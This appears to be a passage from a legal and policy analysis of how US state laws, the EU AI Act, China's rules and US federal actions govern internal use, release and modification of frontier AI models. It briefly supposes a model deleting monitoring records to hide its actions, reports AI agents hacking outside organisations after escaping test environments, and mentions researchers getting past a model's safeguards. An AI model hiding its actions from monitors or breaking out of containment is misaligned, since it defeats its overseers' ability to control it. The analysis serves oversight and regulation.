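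Large developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must also show the reports every quarter to officers and directors who are not accused in them. These protections also cover a frontier developer's other general-purpose models, so a member of the example developer's risk team could report a danger in April 2027, before the model reaches the 10^26 threshold.

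The Illinois General Assembly adopted similar rules and added the state's emergency management agency to the list of authorities employees can approach. Illinois also changed its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the AI law. The change doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure, so it might protect an employee who talks to a journalist. New York's AI law has no equivalent protection.

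Even good whistleblower protection only helps if employees recognise the danger. Kwon and Casper note that employees must also understand that it matters legally and be willing to risk their careers. The OpenAI staff who let the evaluation continue after June's security alert seem not to have realised how serious it was.

### What the states and the public learn about the example model

By 1 July 2027, the example developer must have a published framework that covers internal use, and current disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. If it considers the planned use extensive, it must also carry out whatever review it has promised in its framework. It doesn't have to tell any of the three states that staff are about to start using a new model.

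Suppose the company sends its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. The one due on 30 June might include an assessment made to prepare for internal use, but it can't describe what happens afterwards. The next is due on 30 September, 15 days after release. Internal use lasts 76 days, which is less than a quarter, so the states might receive no summary during it.

An incident could trigger state reporting duties sooner. Suppose the developer discovers on 10 August that the model has been deleting monitoring records to hide what it was doing, and concludes that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must then report the incident to New York and Illinois by 13 August and to California by 25 August.

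| Date in 2027 | What the states receive | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 July | Disclosure statements (New York and Illinois) and perhaps an early risk assessment in the 30 June summary | The company's framework and its name on two lists |
| 13 August | Incident report (New York and Illinois) | Nothing new |
| 25 August | Incident report (California) | Nothing new |
| 15 September | Nothing beyond the public report | The transparency report |
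| 30 September | First summary that can cover the whole period of internal use | Nothing new |

If California and New York have finished reviewing the August incident, they must include it in their reports to state leaders on 1 January 2028, without naming the company. Illinois's first report isn't due until a year later. The transparency report on 15 September must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and give the model's release date. It doesn't have to mention that staff had already been using the model for 11 weeks.

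## Does the EU AI Act reach a model used only inside the company?

The European Commission thinks the AI Act sometimes covers a model used only inside the company. Unlike the three state laws, the Act's articles don't mention internal deployment by name, and its duties on general-purpose models apply only when a company places a model on the EU market. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market. Apollo Research argues that most internal uses count, while some lawyers think the Act's research exemptions cover unreleased models.

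### Two events that trigger the Act

A company places a product on the market when it first supplies the product for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. It puts a product into service when it supplies the product for first use, either directly to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union".

Putting into service, which includes own use and so seems to cover internal deployment, applies only to AI systems. The Act distinguishes these from models. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface, software tools and access to files. The weights that the example developer finishes training on 30 June 2027 are a model, and the coding assistant that its engineers open the next day is a system containing that model. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that place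 systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models the article lists only placing on the market.

The distinction between models and systems matters because the duties to assess systemic risk, secure the weights and report serious incidents apply to models. An internal coding assistant might well count as a system put into service, but unless the company used it for something prohibited or high-risk, the company would have few duties under the Act. The dispute is therefore about whether using a system internally can count as placing its model on the market.

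### Apollo's case for coverage

Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, that the Act can reach a model used only inside the company. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union, and Pistillo argues that a developer does this when it gives an internal system to its staff in Europe. The definition refers to use for the system's "intended purpose", but the provider decides that purpose, and it can be internal work. Article 2(1) covers providers wherever they are based, so it includes an American developer with European staff.

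A model's weights alone can't edit a file or start an experiment. To make the model useful, the developer builds it into a system by connecting it to tools and giving it permissions. Pistillo then cites Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. Under this recital, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". If so, the duties on general-purpose models apply from that moment, even if no customer ever gets access to it.

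Pistillo also makes a more direct argument, that internal use is itself a commercial activity. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and another EU regulation extends the phrase to use in a company's own business. But this reading would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. Pistillo accepts that lawyers may therefore not pursue this argument, and the one from Recital 97 is more persuasive.

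Another argument for covering internal frontier models is Pistillo's warning that, if the Act excluded them and the systems built on them, it would cover a company's weaker internal systems and miss the most dangerous ones. This somewhat overstates the problem, because a system built on a frontier model could still fall under the Act's rules for AI systems. However, the duties designed for systemic risk would not apply, which is still a large gap.

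### How strong is Recital 97?

The first difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang Ying's legal commentary in Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reads this exclusion together with the definitions of a provider and of placing on the market. Zhang argues that the duties to document, test and secure a model therefore apply only once a company has put it on the market, which leaves a structural gap for models still in development.

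Pistillo replies that the exclusion ends when the company puts the system into service, because the model then counts as being on the market. A critic could object that this assumes what Pistillo needs to prove. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, while the article has no such limit. If engineers test a model and the legal department also uses it to review contracts, the recital would no longer exclude it, but the article might.

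A recital also has less legal force than an article. The EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals can help interpret a rule but can't override it. Pistillo relies on that principle to set aside Recital 109, which seems to exempt more research than the articles do. A developer could use the same principle against Recital 97, since Article 2(1) doesn't mention putting models into service. The best reply to the developer is that Recital 97 only explains what placing on the market includes. That interpretation is reasonable, but a court that began with the ordinary meaning of "market" might reject it.

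The most serious problem is in Recital 97 itself, which provides that the duties on models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence only in a footnote. The words "in any case" suggest that the sentence limits the rule about integration, so the memorandum's conclusion that deployment inside a company triggers the Act, with a narrow exception for science, seems too broad.

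But the same sentence is also evidence that the Act covers some internal use. Legislators would have had no reason to exempt only certain internal processes if all of them were already outside the Act.

### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 treats research aimed at a product differently, exempting it only until the company puts the result into service or on the market. A company that uses an internal model to build its next commercial model would therefore struggle to rely on Article 2(6).

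The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate category for research connected with developing products. By analogy, the AI Act would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a system that makes the company's chips run more efficiently or improves its training methods.

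The analogy is useful but has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is not a small laboratory experiment, but it is still science. EU data protection law also treats scientific research as a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. A company may not know whether a new learning method is pure research until it decides whether to use it in a product. Even so, the word "sole" makes the exemption hard to claim for a model that staff also use for ordinary work, or that the company intends to sell.

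Article 2(8) is a better defence for an incident like the one in 2026. It excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo interprets this as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external, so the exemption would end when staff start using the system. It is unclear whether the exemption covers everything before that point, including pretraining and post-training.

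If the example developer's hacking test went wrong in the last week of June 2027, before staff got the model, the test would fall under the exemption even on Pistillo's reading. If the test went wrong in August, the developer could no longer say that it came before internal deployment. The developer could still argue that entering service means release to customers, although the words "for own use" count against this.

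The Act does not extend this exemption to testing in real-world conditions. That phrase seems to describe tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, though a regulator might argue that it also covers an evaluation connected to the internet. The phrase fits poorly when the company mistakenly believed it had sealed off the test environment.

### Does it matter where the staff are?

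Under the Act, a company puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that nobody knows how strictly courts will interpret this. If engineers in a Paris or Dublin office can open the internal system, the link to the Union is fairly clear. A company that gives access only to staff in California has a much stronger case that it isn't using the system in the Union, even if it sells other models in Europe.

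Article 2(1)(c) might close part of this gap, because it covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company runs an automated research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff. That could bring the system within the Act, but not obviously the model. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market only if the provider makes the system available on the market or puts it into service, and here the developer would have sent only the system's findings to Europe.

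### The Commission's interpretation

In the FAQ on its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says that a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model internally for work that is essential to a product or service it offers others, or that affects people's rights in the Union. This closely follows the end of Recital 97 but restates the recital's exemption as a rule for what counts. Pistillo cites the guidelines as confirming that internal use can count, but quotes their example without these conditions.

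The Commission's test covers less than Pistillo's. It probably wouldn't cover a model that only summarises minutes for the developer's managers, but it would cover one that screens European job applicants, because that affects their rights. Writing software is harder to classify. The FAQ doesn't define "essential", and a company might say that its engineers could do the same work more slowly without the model. That would be hard to believe from a developer that depends on AI for most of its code. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei as saying in 2025 that AI was generating about 90% of the code inside Anthropic.

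Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. But the guidelines are not binding, so a developer fined by the Commission over an internal model could challenge their interpretation of the Act in court.

### What the AI Office has done since the break-ins

The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent in August 2026, dealt partly with internal safety. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific panel that one of the topics was security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes her speech in Dublin five days later, where she listed "security, external evaluation and monitoring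 how models are used".

On the day of that speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Constantin adds that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach.

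These requests suggest that the AI Office considers the safety of test environments part of its remit, but they don't show that it thinks the Act covers every internal model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have security duties for their released models, so the Office has good reason to ask how each company contains its agents, whether or not the Act covers the model that escaped. Timing could also be a problem in the OpenAI case, because the attack on Hugging Face happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission could impose fines.

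The uncertainty affects other companies too. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The EU says its existing rules give regulators the powers they need, but legal experts question how far those powers extend.

Staffing may limit how many such cases the AI Office can pursue. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety before the new powers took effect.

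### What the Code adds for companies that signed it

The Code of Practice's wording fits internal deployment better than the Act's. Signatories' commitment to proceed only if the systemic risk is acceptable extends to "use" of a model, which the Code's glossary defines as including the signatory's own use. For a covered model, this commitment is step 3 on the four-step scale, which is more than the state laws require before internal use. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider one of the main dangers of internal deployment.

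However, Kwon and Casper point out that signatories set their own risk tiers and criteria, and could treat an internal environment as lower-risk and needing fewer safeguards. The Code also can't extend the Act, so if a model is outside the Act's scope, a signatory can argue that the Code doesn't apply to it either.

Under the Code, the AI Office receives less information about internal models than about released ones. A signatory must submit the Model Report, the Code's most detailed document, when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives reports of serious incidents and the safety framework, which describes the company's procedures at a high level.

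This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Recital 97 argument, which Kwon and Casper also accept. If integrating a model into an internal system places it on the market, the developer should have to provide a Model Report at that point too. The AI Office could insist on one only if it knew that the model existed. Providers must notify the Commission before a large training run, but that duty may not cover a model meant only for internal use. The Commission's FAQ describes it as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer that doesn't intend to release a model could decide that it doesn't need to notify the Commission.

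### When an internal incident becomes reportable

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a form for these reports, and filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports could be the AI Office's best source of information about internal models, but it isn't clear which incidents providers must report.

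The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). An agent that copies private code from another company's servers may not have caused any of these. The Code is more likely to cover this case, because signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, even if they never release the model involved.

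OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents of this kind may not be. In one disputed case, OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The Office evidently learned of it without a formal report, but it can't count on doing so when an incident leaves no trace outside the company.

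### Three internal models compared

The example model is the easiest to bring within the Act, because its developer plans to release it in Europe on 15 September 2027. The Commission considers the model's lifecycle to have begun with pretraining in March, so it expects the developer to manage systemic risk during the 76 days of internal use. This doesn't depend on Recital 97. The developer could argue that the model remains a research model until release, but it would be disagreeing with the Commission, which will oversee the model from September.

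Recital 97 could still change the dates. If Pistillo is right and European staff use the model from 1 July, the developer has placed it on the market that day, and the Model Report and the public summary of training data are due then instead of on 15 September. Requiring a public summary for a product the public can't yet use would be strange, which is some evidence that the legislators were not thinking of internal deployment. A cautious developer could avoid the question by keeping European staff off the model until 15 September.

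Suppose the developer trains a second model purely for experiments, gives access only to researchers in California, and never releases it. The research exemptions and the location of the staff both weigh against the Act covering this model. If it escaped during an experiment and stole Europeans' personal data, the theft would affect people's rights, but the Commission's test is whether an internal process affects rights, and it is doubtful that such an accident counts as an internal process. Much the same doubt applies to the internal research model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

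A third model also stays inside the company, but staff use it to write most of the training software for the example model and to generate some of its data. The Commission has a much better argument that the Act reaches this model, because the example model is released as a product for third parties, the internal model may be essential to making it, and the work is product-oriented research. The developer could reply that "essential" refers to running a service that customers already use, not to developing a future one. It could also dispute whether the use took place in the Union. Even if the developer won, the AI Office would still receive some information through the example model's own documentation.

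| Internal model | Main argument for coverage | Main argument against | What the AI Office would probably receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 1 July to 14 September | The Commission's lifecycle begins with pretraining | It is still a research model until release | February's notice, the framework and any serious-incident reports |
| Research model, never released | Recital 97, if European staff use it within a system | Scientific research or testing, and no use in the EU | The framework, and perhaps an incident report |
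| Internal model that helps build the example model | It is essential to a product for third parties | "Essential" may mean running a current service | The framework, any incident reports, and indirect information when the example model is released |

If the developer cancelled the example model's release in August but kept using it internally, the case for coverage would weaken, even though the model's abilities and access to the company's systems would stay the same. The developer would no longer be preparing to place the model on the market, so the AI Office would have to rely on Recital 97 and the Commission's test for internal processes.

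## What must happen before a model is released?

More duties fall due at a model's release than at any other point in its development. Legislators find release easy to regulate because it is a public event with a date and gives outsiders their first chance to use the model. In the EU and the American states, most of these duties require the developer to produce documents. China's internet regulator can block a service from launching. The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic to take two models offline three days after their release.

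### The EU's Model Report

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must also send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place the model on the EU market. The report describes the model and its expected uses, the tests the company ran, samples of the model's answers, and the safeguards.

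The most important part is the company's justification for going ahead, which must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and how large a safety margin it has allowed. The company must also name the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. If the argument rests on the model being unable to complete a cyberattack without expert help, for example, the AI Office can tell what evidence would undermine it. The company must also say who made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

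The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and may not see all of it before release. If the Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version containing the justification and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Act lets providers choose between internal and outside testing, so a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue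 that its own tests are enough.

The Code recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Four weeks is probably enough to run established tests, but it is little time to discover unexpected behaviour. Even with all its own records, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to get from its first warning about its agents to a proper investigation.

### Public reports in the American states

The transparency reports that California, New York and Illinois require are public, but they contain much less than a Model Report. The basic version gives the model's intended uses, release date, languages, types of output and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and how much they used outside evaluators. They can include all of this in the system card, the technical document that most leading companies already publish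 with a new model.

None of the three states requires a developer to use outside evaluators before release. A company that used none can say so in its report and release the model the same day. The disclosure may still influence developers that don't want to look careless, since customers and journalists can compare companies.

### China's filing rule

China's Interim Measures set stricter requirements for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which include most general-purpose chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets tests for the finished model as well as for its training data. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should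 not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

Unlike the EU and state documents, the filing under China's Interim Measures can delay a launch. But the tests mainly cover what a model says, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could use a powerful model internally, or sell it only abroad, without filing under them.

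### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".

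The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

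Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this can be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order sets no penalty for a company that stays out. It is at step 0 on the four-step scale because it requires nothing of developers, but a company that joins and keeps its promise would be at step 1.

The order is narrow as well as voluntary. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

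The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, 28 organisations asked the president to release it. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some details may have to stay secret. But they argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress can't write good legislation without seeing it.

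At a meeting on 4 August, officials told more than a dozen AI companies that the testing would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for now, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for Yicai. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, since testing before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

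Government testing before release predates the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre examine their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The centre looks at cybersecurity, misuse and wider risks to national security.

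These agreements are voluntary, and they don't bar a company from releasing a model that tests badly. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic commits to give government partners access to both its most advanced models and their safeguards before broad release, to assign technical staff to work with the testers, and to provide computing power for the tests. The commitment covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but Anthropic doesn't specify who decides which models qualify.

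The centre may struggle to do this work well. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Another version of the story, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI's new name, and reports that its staff now also answer informally to a White House office. If the centre found a serious problem in a model but the White House wanted it released, outsiders might never hear about the problem.

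### How the government stopped two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, including those inside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

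The department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless requests more often.

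Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the episode the first known use of such controls.

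According to 高, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 that month to only a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Officials approved the partners one by one.

### Does the government now have to approve a release?

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". This suggests that the administration already requires approval in practice, but they make the remark in passing and don't give evidence for it.

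The June order expressly does not require developers to ask anyone before releasing a covered frontier model. Anthropic didn't need a licence to launch Fable 5 on 9 June either, since the department imposed a licence requirement only afterwards.

It is much closer to the truth as a description of how the administration behaved in June. Section 3(c) limits only what the order authorises, so it doesn't stop Commerce from using its separate powers over exports. A letter from the department took effect immediately and cut off a company's best models for more than two weeks. After that, most companies would surely rather ask first. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology whom 高 quotes, calls the result a "soft compliance" system, in which companies can't really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

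But the evidence for a general approval rule is weak. It comes mainly from two companies' models in one month, and the testing framework excludes open-weight models. An export licence covers only foreign users, so a developer that could verify its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans throughout. Federal approval is therefore not a legal condition for release, but the government has shown that it can stop a release it dislikes, and companies have to plan for that.

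### The promise to hire auditors

Six companies have promised to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report the date as a deadline that the White House's "SI Force" set for frontier developers, but it is not a rule for the whole industry.

AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on 29 September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists it among that month's voluntary measures. In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. That gives it until about 12 February 2027.

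The accord set no dates for its four commitments. The task force and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which likewise calls the accord "nonbinding".

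A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model in January and receive the first audit in the summer. Missing the deadline would break a public promise but not the law, unless the company had written the commitment into its safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, is binding regardless of what a company's framework says.

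### Releases to selected partners

A release to a few partners has features of both internal and external deployment. Mythos 5, for example, went to users outside Anthropic, but only to a few that Anthropic had chosen, and it had fewer safeguards than the public version. The rules differ considerably in how they treat such releases.

| Rules | Does a release to partners count? |
|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Yes, unless access is mainly for development or evaluation (or, in Illinois, research) |
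| EU AI Act | Probably, if a partner in the EU gets the model for commercial use; no, if every partner is elsewhere |
| China, Interim Measures | Probably not, if the service isn't open to the public |
| US executive order | Yes, the 30 days of government access come before it |

In the three states, the difficult cases are those where a partner's purpose is unclear. A bank that runs a model to find flaws in its own software is using it, so the developer must publish a transparency report before the bank gets access. But many partners use a model and evaluate it at the same time. A developer could run a long "research preview" with hundreds of companies, collect their comments, and argue that evaluation was the main purpose. That argument would get weaker as partners came to depend on the model for daily work, but the laws don't limit how long a preview can last or how many companies can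 join.

A similar problem arises when a partner version and a public version share the same weights. The state laws require a report on the model, and a developer could publish one that focuses on the version with more safeguards and includes little about the other.

Limited release can still be a sensible precaution because it gives people who maintain important software time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. This is the purpose of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme. Limited release also gives the chosen companies an advantage. Ropes & Gray warn that the June order could create a tiered system in which some businesses get the most capable models early and the government helps decide which ones. The order has no published criteria for choosing them.

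### Which rules can stop a release?

A rule at step 3 makes release conditional on something, but often the condition is one that the developer can meet by itself. Few of these rules let an outsider say no:

| Rule | What it asks for before release | Step | Who can stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, decision to proceed | A finding that the systemic risk is acceptable | 3 | The company; the AI Office can also restrict or recall a model in extreme cases |
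| EU Code, Model Report | A report to the AI Office | 2 | Nobody, through the report alone |
| State transparency reports | A public report | 2 | Nobody |
| New York and Illinois disclosure statements | A current statement on file | 3 | Nobody, once the company has filed |
| China's filing rule | A security assessment and a filing | 3 | The internet regulator |
| US executive order and testing agreements | Early access, if the company agrees | 0, or 1 for participants | Nobody |
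| White House accord | Nothing tied to a particular release | 0, or 1 for participants | Nobody |
| US export controls | A licence for foreign users, if Commerce demands one | 3 | The Commerce Department |

China's rule, one of the two strongest powers in the table, applies to every public service of the relevant kind, and providers can read the tests in advance. The other, the American export controls, applied to one company's models after release. The company says it had not received detailed reasons when it shut the models off. Anthropic itself now wants both binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers and a transparent process for government involvement in releases.

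Courts may also restrict some developers. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. Such a court order would bind only OpenAI.

### The example model's release

The example developer plans to release its model generally on 15 September 2027. Suppose that it first gives the model to 20 American software companies on 1 September, so that they can look for flaws in their own products. It also decides to take part in the federal framework, and the NSA has found that the model is a covered frontier model. If the rules stay as they are in December 2026, its calendar looks like this:

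| Date in 2027 | What happens | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | The government gets access, if the developer offers the full 30 days | No |
| 17 August | Outside evaluators start work, at the latest, to have 20 business days before general release | The Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, but only recommends the 20 days |
| 1 September | The 20 companies get access, and the three states' transparency reports are due | Yes |
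| 15 September | The model goes on sale in the EU and elsewhere, and the Model Report is due along with the data documents described earlier | The Act's duties are binding; the Model Report is how a signatory shows that it meets them |
| 6 October | The full Model Report is due, if the developer sent an interim version | As above |

The partner programme makes the state reports due two weeks earlier, because using the model to find flaws in a company's own products counts as ordinary use. The European date stays the same because all 20 companies are American and use the model in the United States. If one of them let its engineers in Dublin use the model on 1 September, the developer might have placed it on the EU market that day, in which case the Model Report would be two weeks late.

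Suppose that on 10 September the outside evaluators find that the model can break into a common type of industrial control system. The developer must reconsider whether the systemic risk is acceptable, and under the Code it can go ahead only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable. It could add a filter, repeat the tests over the weekend, decide that the risk is now acceptable and release the model on schedule. The AI Office would find the evaluators' report and the developer's reasoning in the Model Report, possibly on 6 October.

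The state laws would not delay the release unless the developer had promised in its own framework to delay in such a case. The federal testers might have found the same weakness in August. The June order would not let them forbid the release, but the Commerce Department could send the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received.

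## Which changes and incidents after release trigger new duties?

Eleven weeks after the example model goes on sale, its developer connects it to new tools. The developer may make many other changes, and customers may use the model to cause harm. The three state laws require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, and the developer writes its own test for what is substantial. The EU's Code of Practice requires a new assessment when a change undermines the developer's earlier argument that the risk was acceptable. The state laws and the Code also require developers to report serious incidents, but the deadlines and the kinds of harm covered differ a lot.

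### How a released model changes

Further training changes a model's weights. Without changing the weights, a developer can also give the model new tools, let it use more computing power per answer, rewrite its system instructions (the text it receives before each conversation), adjust its filters, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

None of the three state laws defines "substantially modified". The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, could be read two ways. Its rule on which computing counts towards the threshold refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that a substantial modification is a change to the weights. But the law also defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" that produces outputs from inputs, and that could include the tools and filters around the weights.

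The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. It gives examples of grounds for revising a Model Report, the document a company sends the AI Office to justify releasing a model. They include further post-training, additional tools and more computing per answer, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do.

| Change | New transparency report in the states? | Revised Model Report under the Code? |
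|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes, if it meets the developer's test | Yes, if the effect is material |
| New tools | Only if the developer's test covers tools | Yes, if the effect is material |
| More computing per answer | Only if the test covers it | Yes, if the effect is material |
| New system instructions | Probably not | Only if behaviour changes materially |
| Weaker filters | Unclear | Yes, if the safety argument relied on them |
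| Stronger filters | Probably not | Usually not |
| Published weights | Unclear, since the model itself is the same | Very likely, since users can remove safeguards |

Publishing a released model's weights may be the most consequential thing a developer can do with it, because it is irreversible. Yet a company that has already sold access to the model over the internet could argue that publishing the weights creates neither a new model nor a modified one, so it owes the states no new report.

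### Who decides whether a change is big enough?

In all three states, the developer first decides whether a change to a model triggers new duties. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The state can fine a developer for ignoring its own test, but the developer can choose a test that few changes would meet. Smaller frontier developers must also report modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so their test may be unknown outside the company.

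Large developers will be in the same position in Illinois during 2027. The Illinois General Assembly delayed the framework but not the transparency reports, so the duty to report a modified version begins a year before the duty to explain what counts as one. Most of these companies will already have published criteria for this in California.

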